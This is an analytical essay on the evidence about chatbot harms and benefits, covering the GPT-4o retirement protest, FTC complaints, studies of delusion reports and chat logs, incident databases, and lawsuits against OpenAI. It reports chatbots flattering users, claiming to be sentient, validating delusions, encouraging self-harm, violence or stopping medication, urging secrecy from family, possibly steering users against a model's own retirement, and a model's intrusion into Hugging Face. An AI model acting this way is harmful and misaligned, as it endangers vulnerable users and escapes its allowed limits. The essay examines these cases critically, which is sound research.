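In late September Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models now had more of the warmth people had asked for, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o in custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

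Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that the 0.1 per cent of users choosing GPT-4o amounted to about 100,000 people. The percentage probably understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it. If OpenAI counted all its users, and only the one in twenty who paid could choose the model, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those with a choice. Some people may also have stopped choosing GPT-4o because ChatGPT kept switching them away from it.

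### What the protest shows about benefit

The protesters were a small and very active group. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from nine days in August 2025, which came from only 381 accounts. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages up to March 2026, from 6,270 accounts. People who had disliked GPT-4o had no reason to join the protest, and neither did anyone who had given it up in May because it fed a delusion.

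Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, Wu found that 37 per cent mentioned trust, emotional support or the relationship, 31 per cent mentioned its style or the quality of its answers, and 11 per cent mentioned personal support and shared history, including help with work or study. Appeals to users' rights appeared in 29 per cent. Lai found that posts about losing the choice of model were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (28 against 15 per cent). Part of the anger was therefore about how OpenAI removed GPT-4o, and that part is not evidence for or against the model's benefits.

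These users are in one respect better witnesses than most people who write testimonials, because they lost GPT-4o overnight and could compare it with its replacement. A novelist who says that GPT-5 gave her worse ideas for the same book is well placed to judge. Users' comparisons of their mood before and after the change are less reliable, because losing a confidant without notice is upsetting even if the replacement is just as good.

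The main worry is that some people think they feel better after talking to ChatGPT but are "unknowingly nudged away from their longer term well-being", as Altman wrote in a post quoted in Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy*. If so, the most attached users could be both the most grateful and among the worst affected. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can influence them to oppose its retirement, in which case their protests would be partly a product of the model.

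There is some evidence that the model the protesters preferred was less safe for some of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But the psychiatrists judged the models' replies rather than how users fared, and a lonely person may do better with a chatbot they will talk to than with a more competent one they find cold. Stephanie Johnson, a psychologist who spoke to Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought that isolated or neurodivergent people could benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot. She also expected some users to grieve for GPT-4o as they would for a friend.

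Critics can also take the worry about dependence too far. If they treat every expression of gratitude as a symptom of it, no user could give evidence that the product helped.

Users of models other than GPT-4o have protested in similar ways. About 200 people attended a mock funeral for Anthropic's Claude 3 models in August 2025, and *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that users are now mourning that model and calling its replacement inferior. If people protest whenever a company retires a popular model, a protest is weak evidence that the model was good for them.

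Users' protests at losing a product don't show whether it was good for them. A diabetic without insulin and a smoker without cigarettes will both feel worse within days, and both might sign a petition, even though the diabetic is in danger and the smoker will eventually be better off. OpenAI knew which accounts were using GPT-4o just before it retired the model, so it could have invited a random sample of those users to report how they were doing then and again six months later. It would also have needed a comparison group of similar people who kept the model, or a good substitute for that group.

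Most public evidence from after GPT-4o's retirement comes from people who still want the model back. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that in October 2026 campaigners were asking OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that it would survive without the company. Their persistence shows that the loss was lasting for some people, but not how many others recovered within a few weeks.

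## Complaints and case reports of harm

People who believe that a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them don't always tell its developer. Some complain to the government instead, and others go to a support group, a newspaper or a doctor. Much of what psychiatrists know about "AI psychosis", a popular name for psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen during heavy chatbot use, comes from press stories and reports on single patients, according to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026). *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) includes 119 articles, of which only seven are about AI psychosis.

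### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

In March 2025 a mother in Utah told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, that her son was having a delusional breakdown. She said ChatGPT was advising him not to take his medication and telling him his parents were dangerous. She had been unable to find a phone number for OpenAI.

The FTC received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in about a year, according to *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*, a Gizmodo article based on a public records request. Some concerned subscriptions that were hard to cancel, fake ChatGPT websites, or bad advice about feeding a puppy. Gizmodo printed eight complaints, most of them about delusions or severe distress. It chose them because they stood out, so readers can't tell from them what share of the 93 described a crisis. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes about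 200 complaints against several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Many of these are also about routine matters such as usage limits and a lack of customer support, and a few people had confused xAI with a cryptocurrency service. Neither outlet could verify the complaints.

ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time of Gizmodo's article. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 18 per cent of them, or 126 million, were American. The FTC therefore received fewer than one complaint per million American users in a year. Far more people than that have probably had trouble cancelling a subscription, so the count mostly reflects how rarely people report chatbot problems to the FTC.

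Even fraud victims, who have usually lost money, seldom complain to the government. Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, used three FTC surveys and found that fewer than 3 per cent of victims had complained to any government body, and fewer than 1 per cent to a state or federal one. People with more education were more likely to complain. About 20 per cent of victims of debt-relief fraud complained to the government or the Better Business Bureau, a private consumer organisation, compared with under 1 per cent of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product. If complaint rates for chatbots vary as much between types of harm, complaints are a poor guide to how common each type is.

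A complaint can also describe the wrong harm. One user in North Carolina accused OpenAI of stealing their "soulprint" and more than 240 pieces of intellectual property. An official sorting complaints by subject might file this one under theft, though a sibling might have described the same weeks as a breakdown. A complaint from Washington state contains the assertion that the user "was not hallucinating" and is presented as testimony "from within the system itself", which suggests that ChatGPT wrote part of it.

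Some complaints of harm include a testimonial. One person told the FTC that their psychiatrist had seen them improve with the help of GPT-4o, and that they shook uncontrollably and could not eat when OpenAI removed the model. A simple tally would count this only as a report of harm, although the person was complaining that OpenAI had taken away something that helped.

### What users and relatives reported

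The largest collection of detailed accounts comes from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. It gathered them through a form on its website from August 2025 to February 2026. Hamilton Morrin and colleagues at King's College London analysed them in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, published in September 2026.

The group received 137 responses from users and 100 from people close to a user. The researchers removed non-responses, duplicates and accounts with too little detail, which left 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand reports. This screening discarded 31 per cent of the responses from users but only 10 per cent of those from people close to them. If some of the discarded responses came from people too unwell to write a clear account, the screening removed some of the worst first-hand cases.

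Pairs of clinicians coded what each report mentioned, and a third rater settled their disagreements. They found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 of the 185 reports. In 58 of these the beliefs were grandiose, and in 47 the person believed that the AI was conscious. According to the accounts, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of the 102. Four reports, all second-hand, described a suicide.

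| The report mentioned | First-hand reports (95) | Second-hand reports (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| A first episode of mental illness | 31.6% | 58.9% |
| Admission to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| The chatbot encouraging harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |
| An earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% |

In psychiatry, insight is a person's awareness that they are ill. Loss of insight was 37.9 percentage points more common in second-hand reports than in first-hand ones, and Morrin and colleagues suggest that people who lack insight may not recognise or report their own delusions. A man who believes he has discovered faster-than-light travel has no reason to report harm until he stops believing it, but his wife can report it before then. First-hand reports therefore tend to miss people who are still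 deluded, which is a form of survivorship bias. Consistent with this explanation, all eight reports that mentioned a recovery were first-hand, while 24 of the 30 that described continuing symptoms were second-hand.

Morrin and colleagues also suggest a rival explanation, that relatives may report the more severe or conspicuous cases. If so, second-hand reports would exaggerate how often people harmed by chatbots lose insight. The hospital figures offer little support for this, because admissions were almost equally common in the two groups and each group had eight involuntary ones. But admissions are an imperfect measure of severity, because people without insight often refuse treatment. All four deaths were also in one group. Both explanations could be partly right, and collecting a first-hand and a second-hand account of the same person would help to distinguish them.

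The questions on the forms probably explain some of the other gaps. Isolation was 53.9 percentage points more common in second-hand reports, but the form for relatives and friends included a direct question about whether the person had isolated themselves. It had no question about earlier diagnoses, which explains why so few of these reports mention one. A first episode of mental illness was also nearly twice as common in second-hand reports, but some of those people may have had an earlier illness that went unreported for the same reason.

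Relatives miss things that users know. Twenty users reported that the chatbot had encouraged harm, but only one relative or friend did, probably because few relatives or friends had read the conversations. Twelve first-hand reports concerned someone under 18, compared with one second-hand report. Parents may not know that a child is using a chatbot this way. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl with delusions whose parents found thousands of chatbot messages only after confiscating her phone.

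The count of 102 is also less certain than it looks. Before the third rater stepped in, the pairs agreed in 71 per cent of reports on whether delusions were present. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.52. The researchers attribute this moderate agreement to short accounts that did not always make clear how firmly someone held a belief. Agreement about recovery was lower, with a kappa of 0.35.

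Morrin and co-author Thomas Pollak declare that OpenAI funds other mental health research they do but had no role in this study. Another co-author, Etienne Brisson, runs the Human Line Project. If these ties had any influence, they would probably bias the study in opposite directions. The King's College researchers did the coding and analysis independently.

### What the chatbots wrote

A relative's account rarely includes the conversation itself. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues obtained the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The logs, which came through the Human Line Project, journalists or a public appeal, contained 391,562 messages. One of the users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

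The researchers read samples of the logs and defined 28 codes for things a message might do, such as express a delusion or imply that the chatbot is sentient. Google's Gemini model then applied the codes to every message. In a check of 560 messages, Gemini agreed moderately with the majority of human raters (kappa of 0.57). Two researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts.

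More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic by these codes. About 21 per cent claimed or implied sentience, and 37.5 per cent attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56 per cent of the time, and encouraged or facilitated it 10 per cent of the time. They discouraged violence after only 17 per cent of the violent messages. The paper gives both 17 and 33 per cent for how often they encouraged it.

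One user threatened to kill people at an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her, then described her joining him in retribution.

It is hard to learn from these logs why people became deluded, because the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group of unharmed users. Their definition of sycophancy also includes restating what the user said, which 36 per cent of the chatbots' messages did. A chatbot may do that just as often when helping with a cover letter. Without logs from ordinary users, nobody can tell whether a sycophancy rate of 70 per cent is unusually high.

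The same caution applies to the finding that conversations continued for more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Romantic messages may keep people talking, or people who are already attached may both talk longer and exchange more of these messages. Moore and colleagues call for research that could separate cause from correlation. They acknowledge a gift from OpenAI and computing credits from OpenAI and Google.

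### News reports and incident databases

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people in crisis for the *New York Times*, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT told a mother in Maine that she could talk to spirits in another dimension, and an accountant in New York that he was living in a simulation. It told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and that he should warn national security agencies.

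About one in five of these people went to hospital, roughly the same proportion as in the Human Line Project's reports. Newspapers and support groups both tend to hear about serious cases, so the similar figures don't establish that a fifth of people harmed by chatbots need hospital treatment. Adding the three totals would probably count some people more than once, because some of the 19 users whose logs Moore and colleagues studied had appeared in prominent news stories, and others came from the same support group as the 185 reports.

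News reports rarely include independent medical evidence. Chung and colleagues found that 34 of 61 articles relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, and one cited police or medical documents. Deaths featured in 19 of 21 articles about minors, compared with 17 of 35 about adults. The 12 minors in the first-hand reports to the Human Line Project had all survived, and most harm to teenagers is probably nonfatal. Someone who read only the news coverage could easily conclude that most children harmed by chatbots die.

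Two public databases are meant to record harm from AI more systematically, but both depend heavily on news reports. Volunteers submit articles and other documents to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide which describe an incident. It held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues examined it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort news stories. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", meaning events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

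An incident enters these databases only if someone notices the harm, recognises that AI was involved and keeps a record. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, and the report has to be found and judged relevant. The databases are therefore likely to include a shocking chatbot reply that an American posts online, but to miss slow harm to someone who speaks another language and has no lawyer.

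Mengesha and colleagues examined the databases' entries on chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it. The OECD database had eight matching entries for the United States in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one case remained from 2024 and three from 2025. Some of the duplicates occur because the software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a follow-up story a month later can become a new incident.

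The AI Incident Database had two matching entries in 2024 and 12 in 2025, but the number of harms they described rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries, one based on an OpenAI statement about users with suicidal thoughts and the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot characters. The apparent surge in harm therefore came mostly from a change in the kind of document in the database.

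The researchers then estimated the trend from the number of users and OpenAI's published figures. By their calculation, American users had about 4 million conversations seeking support over suicide or self-harm in 2024, and the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million of them. In 2025 there were 12 million such conversations and 4 million bad responses. The number of bad responses rose by two-thirds, but their share fell from 60 to 33 per cent. Anyone counting cases in the news would therefore have missed an improvement in the chatbots.

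This estimate is rough because it assumes that OpenAI's figures hold for every other company's chatbot and counts poor replies instead of injuries. The researchers' model gives a 59 per cent probability that the harm per conversation fell while use grew, and a 10 per cent probability that the problem was getting worse on both counts. In the remaining 32 per cent the trend was unclear.

### Publicity, market share and earlier illness

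Publicity affects all of these collections. A wife who has never heard of AI psychosis may put her husband's behaviour down to stress. After reading about a similar case, she may recognise the chatbot's part in it, or she may blame the chatbot for an illness that would have developed anyway. Either way, the number of reports rises, as it did after the television items about venlafaxine.

The Human Line Project's form also skews its reports toward harm. People whom a chatbot has helped have no reason to visit the site, and relatives who fill in the form have to say what "type of harm" the chatbot caused. The survey of Replika users was skewed in the opposite direction.

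ChatGPT accounts for 126 of the 185 reports, or 68 per cent, and for 72 per cent of the articles that Chung and colleagues reviewed. These shares aren't evidence that it is unusually dangerous, because Mengesha and colleagues cite estimates that ChatGPT received between 60 and 75 per cent of web traffic to the main AI chatbots. It would therefore account for most of the reports even if all the chatbots were equally risky. The form for relatives also listed ChatGPT as an option, while anyone reporting Gemini or Claude had to choose "Other" and type the name.

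Dividing reports by rough user counts gives a fairer comparison between ChatGPT and Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters that also appeared on the list. Character.AI had 15 reports and about 45 million monthly users in 2025, or 0.33 reports per million users. ChatGPT had 126 reports and about 700 million weekly users, or 0.18 per million. Character.AI therefore had nearly twice as many reports per user. This is only a weak reason to look more closely at Character.AI, because 15 reports is a small number and its users are younger and may spend more time on it.

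Illness that began before the chatbot use is harder to allow for. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot only after doctors had diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication. That heavy use cannot have caused the original psychosis, although it might have made recovery harder. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man with drug-induced mania whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice.

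Without such a history, a doctor may not be able to tell whether the chatbot use or the illness came first. Mania makes people sleep less and talk more, so a week of all-night conversations could cause an episode or be an early symptom of one. Aquilina's patient had been messaging chatbots for three months before she reached hospital, but she also had a fever and confusion, which made doctors look for a physical illness. Medical records reduce the reliance on volunteered stories. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. Those patients did not have to contact a newspaper or a support group, though someone still had to mention the chatbot and the psychiatrist had to write it down.

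A chatbot can harm a user who was already ill, because making an existing illness worse is also harm. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that between 5 and 15 per cent of people may be prone to delusional thinking, so a product with hundreds of millions of users will reach many of them. But a case report can't show how a user's illness would have gone without the chatbot.

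### What developers changed

OpenAI acted on reports of harm before anyone could say how common the harm was. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that emails to the company, users' accounts online, a sycophantic update to ChatGPT and a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led OpenAI to conclude that the chatbot could endanger some people. Altman wrote that serious problems could arise "for a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states", but the reports could not show that the percentage was very small.

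GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. OpenAI also began searching conversations for discussion of suicide and self-harm, and alerting parents whose children indicate plans to harm themselves. An October 2025 update was meant to recognise distress better and calm the conversation. Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended role-play for users under 18, which Moore and colleagues describe as a response to the harms in the news. This protects teenagers whom the role-play would have harmed, but it also takes the product away from those who benefited, few of whom are likely to appear in any database of incidents.

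By mid-October 2025, Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company began to relax some restrictions. Customers could choose a friendlier personality for ChatGPT, and OpenAI planned to allow erotic conversations for adults.

The Human Line Project's reports are weak evidence for Altman's statement. Among the 86 that gave a date, most of the harm began between April and September 2025, and much less began after that. GPT-5 may have contributed to the drop, but the number of recent cases would have looked low even if the chatbots had become no safer. The form closed on 2 February 2026, and the people in the reports had typically had symptoms for about four months. If someone's delusions began in November, they or a relative had less than three months to recognise them, find the support group and write.

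## Lawsuits and government investigations

People who complain to a company or to the FTC may never get an answer. When a user or family sues, the company must respond to each allegation, preserve the relevant chat logs, hand over internal documents and let employees testify under oath. No reporter or psychiatrist has had this kind of access to a company's records and employees. Both sides also hire experts to argue about what caused the injury. In a memorandum accompanying the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), plaintiffs' lawyers expected to question at least 20 company personnel, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses for the first eight cases against OpenAI.

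Little of this evidence is public yet. Outsiders can read the complaints and some of OpenAI's replies, but the claims in a complaint are allegations until a court has tested them.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 without leaving a note. His parents looked for a reason and found that he had been discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months, according to Futurism's *Don't Look Away*. On 26 August they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

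*Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) summarises the Raines' complaint. Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. The Raines allege that it made itself his closest confidant, encouraged him to kill himself, gave him instructions for doing so, and urged him to hide his intentions from his family. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April, but the last photograph Adam sent scored zero for self-harm risk. If these figures are right, OpenAI had warning signs that his parents lacked.

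According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. That count mixes dangerous replies with good ones, because a reply that urges someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide.

In November 2025, OpenAI argued that a "full reading" of Adam's chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death (Insurance Journal, 2025). According to OpenAI, Adam told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that people he turned to had ignored him. OpenAI also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that the company was accusing Adam of breaking its terms of use by "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

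The 100 referrals and the alleged encouragement could be in the same log. A referral in January would not cancel out dangerous help in April, and a few quoted replies don't show the rest of the conversation. OpenAI complained in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted "selective portions" of the chats, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only part of them sealed. A testimonial never gets this kind of scrutiny, because nobody has both the full log and a reason to look for what the writer left out.

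Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT, but they don't settle the case. In California, a defendant's conduct has to be a substantial factor in the harm, but not the only one. A civil jury also only has to find the plaintiffs' account more likely than not. Even a verdict for the Raines would therefore leave room for doubt about what would have happened to Adam without ChatGPT.

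The case has moved slowly. OpenAI wanted the court to coordinate it with similar cases, which the Raines opposed. On 3 February 2026 a judge ordered coordination and paused all 12 cases until another judge took charge of them. Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees them, and in August he approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). At the start of December the two sides still disagreed on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict liability, the makers of a defective product can be liable for injuries even if they were careful. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, to which this rule would not apply.

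### The later cases

About two dozen suits were pending by 24 July 2026, when plaintiffs' lawyers told the court there could soon be 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). By 1 December the coordinated group had grown to 33 suits (The San Francisco Focal, 2026, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). This growth is poor evidence that ChatGPT became more dangerous during 2026, because the first eight cases all concerned GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025, and their lawyers were already investigating dozens of other potential claims. The group also excludes suits in federal court and in other states.

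Five of the first eight cases concerned suicides, two of them by teenagers. In a more recent case, Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer, is suing over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias, in April 2026. Habib alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised death, and continued the conversation when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, so Mathias's last conversations were presumably with a newer model. If so, the lawsuits now involve more than the version that OpenAI has admitted was too flattering.

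A second group of cases concerns delusions. The *New York Times* had already reported the story of one plaintiff, Toronto corporate recruiter Allan Brooks, so anyone who adds lawsuits to news reports will count him twice. His amended complaint, from Tech Justice Law (2025), alleges that he had no earlier mental illness and suffered severe financial, reputational and emotional harm. The plaintiff in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* already had bipolar disorder and alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions.

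Lawsuits over medical advice are the counterpart of letters like Jason Aten's. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In another case, parents allege that ChatGPT wrote a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping their daughter alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Cause may be easier to establish in the epilepsy case than in a suicide, because the chat log should show whether ChatGPT wrote the schedule and medical records may show whether she followed it.

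Some plaintiffs were harmed by another person who used ChatGPT. A federal judge has refused to halt a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and their families are also suing. They allege that public relations officials at OpenAI overrode its safety team's recommendation to refer the attacker's account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes this, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Complaint forms for users would probably miss such victims, who may never have used ChatGPT.

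Court documents are an unreliable basis for counting cases by type. The plaintiffs' memorandum attributes all five deaths in the first eight cases, including Adam Raine's, to "AI-related delusional disorder, suicidal ideation, and death". But Hendrix's summary of the complaint by Raine's parents describes dependence and encouragement, and mentions no delusions. The lawyers had a reason to describe the cases in the same words, because they were asking the court to handle them together.

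### Which injuries become lawsuits

Before a family can sue over a death, someone has to find the conversations with the chatbot. The Habibs had no information for three months after Lebanese security forces began examining Mathias's devices. Other families can't unlock the phone, or find that the chats are gone, and may never suspect that a chatbot was involved. Those who do suspect it still need a lawyer who will take the case.

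Lawyers who work for a share of the award need a large injury to make a case worthwhile. If a case takes $300,000 of work, has a 30 per cent chance of success and would earn the lawyer a third of the award, the lawyer needs an award of $3 million to break even. A death might justify an award that large, but a month of lost sleep or a lost friendship would not, even if the lawyer could prove from the chat log that the chatbot was to blame.

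Most of the cases that lawyers do accept end before a trial. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) why those that reach one are unusual. In a simplified version of their model, let *J* be the award at stake, and let *p* and *d* be the plaintiff's and defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff wins. A trial costs the two sides *C* in total. Some settlement will leave both better off than a trial unless

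$$(p-d)\,J>C$$

With $10 million at stake and $2 million in costs, a case will go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of the chance of winning is more than 20 percentage points above the defendant's. If a chat log makes the company's fault obvious, both sides will put the plaintiff's chance near 90 per cent and settle. If the log clears the company, both will put it near zero, and the plaintiff will drop the case or never file it. That leaves the doubtful cases for trial. When both sides have the same amount at stake and estimate their chances fairly accurately, the model predicts that plaintiffs will win about half of trials, whether most of the original claims were sound or baseless. Trial results therefore do not show how many claims were sound.

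OpenAI has more at stake in each trial than the family does, because a defeat would encourage other plaintiffs. Suppose losing would cost OpenAI $20 million, while the family would still receive $10 million. With the same trial costs, a trial then makes sense only if OpenAI puts its chance of losing below 40 per cent, however confident the family is. OpenAI would settle the cases it expected to lose and try those it expected to win, so it could win a run of trials even if many claims against it were valid. Priest and Klein's reasoning about unequal stakes may also help explain why patients lose most malpractice trials, since doctors have reputations to protect.

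Settlements can keep what a lawsuit has uncovered from the public. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with several families on undisclosed terms, so no jury will decide what caused the deaths in those cases. In an earlier case, Brooke Melton died in a Chevrolet Cobalt in 2010, and her parents sued General Motors. Their expert compared her ignition switch with a newer one and found that the company had changed the part without changing its number. US regulators had missed this when they decided not to investigate the cars' airbags. But the family settled confidentially in September 2013, and General Motors did not begin its recall until the following February.

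### The states and the FTC

State attorneys general can sue over misleading safety claims without waiting for an injured user to sue. In June 2026 OpenAI received a subpoena from "several states", according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026), published by PBS. The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026) reports a larger coalition. The Miami Herald's *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* cites an unnamed source who said the subpoena covers advertising, user engagement and retention, consumer and health data, minors and older people, and internal policies.

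The engagement and retention records could be the most useful. Unlike a plaintiff's chat log, they cover users who never complained, and they could show whether OpenAI knew that a feature that kept users coming back was also hurting some of them. The subpoena reportedly asks about ChatGPT's effect on users, which could include benefits, but investigators looking for violations have little reason to pursue those.

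Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The eight suits mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide, violence and delusions and given dangerous medical advice, and that OpenAI used flattery and simulated emotion to make users dependent. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. The eight states share lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are identical, so the suits are closer to one argument than to eight independent findings.

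Some official inquiries have little to do with harm to users. In August, state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI to preserve records about an intrusion by one of its models into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Alabama then issued a subpoena over the incident.

The FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). A subpoena shows that officials think a question is worth asking, but neither the number of subpoenas nor the number of states behind them measures harm.

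### Do lawsuits make products safer?

The Raines asked the court to order age verification and parental controls, among other things. On the day they sued, OpenAI published a statement about where its safeguards "can fall short", and it introduced parental controls the next month. The timing suggests that the lawsuit made safety more urgent, but OpenAI might have acted without it, since the strange emails of March 2025 and the sycophantic update that April had already given the company reason to worry.

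The complaint may also have influenced how OpenAI tests its models. The Raines allege that the company had tested GPT-4o almost entirely on isolated prompts, although users were most vulnerable in long conversations. Six months later, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. OpenAI did not credit the lawsuit, and its researchers may have decided independently to test long conversations.

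A court can also compel a company directly. In April 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep blocking the account of a man who had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass his former girlfriend, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order prevented the company from restoring it while the case continued.

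Litigation can also make a company wary of doing or publishing safety research. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, warns that even defendants who win may first have to disclose internal testing and risk assessments. The Raines' argument about isolated prompts relies on safety results that OpenAI published with GPT-5, so they would have had less to quote if OpenAI had published nothing.

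There is evidence of this fear from earlier products. A 2008 General Motors training presentation told employees to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". That affected what people wrote down, but the evidence that fear also stops research is more disputed. In a 2020 Meta study, people who had stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. School districts suing the company allege that it then ended the project and buried the result, as Reuters reported in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). One employee had worried that keeping bad results quiet would make Meta look like a tobacco company. Meta replied that it ended the project because the study's method was flawed. The public learned of the study only because the districts sued.

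No comparable evidence has emerged about OpenAI. Two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI published estimates of how many users showed signs of suicidal planning, which a company trying to avoid bad findings would be unlikely to do. But if lawyers had stopped a study before it started, there would be little evidence of it.

Avoiding research doesn't reliably protect a company either, since the Raines accuse OpenAI of testing too little. A company that finds a fault can tell a jury that it fixed it, but if it leaves the fault in place, its own findings become the plaintiffs' best evidence. The law therefore probably does most to discourage studies whose results would be expensive to act on, such as a test of whether the chatbot warmth that brings users back also makes some of them ill.

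To limit this problem, courts generally don't let plaintiffs in a negligence case use a later safety improvement as proof that the company was careless before. But California's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this rule does not apply to strict liability, reasoning that a mass producer would fix a dangerous product anyway to avoid more injuries and lawsuits. The dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product may therefore also affect whether the Raines can use OpenAI's parental controls as evidence against it. Courts have mostly not protected the internal studies that lead to a repair.

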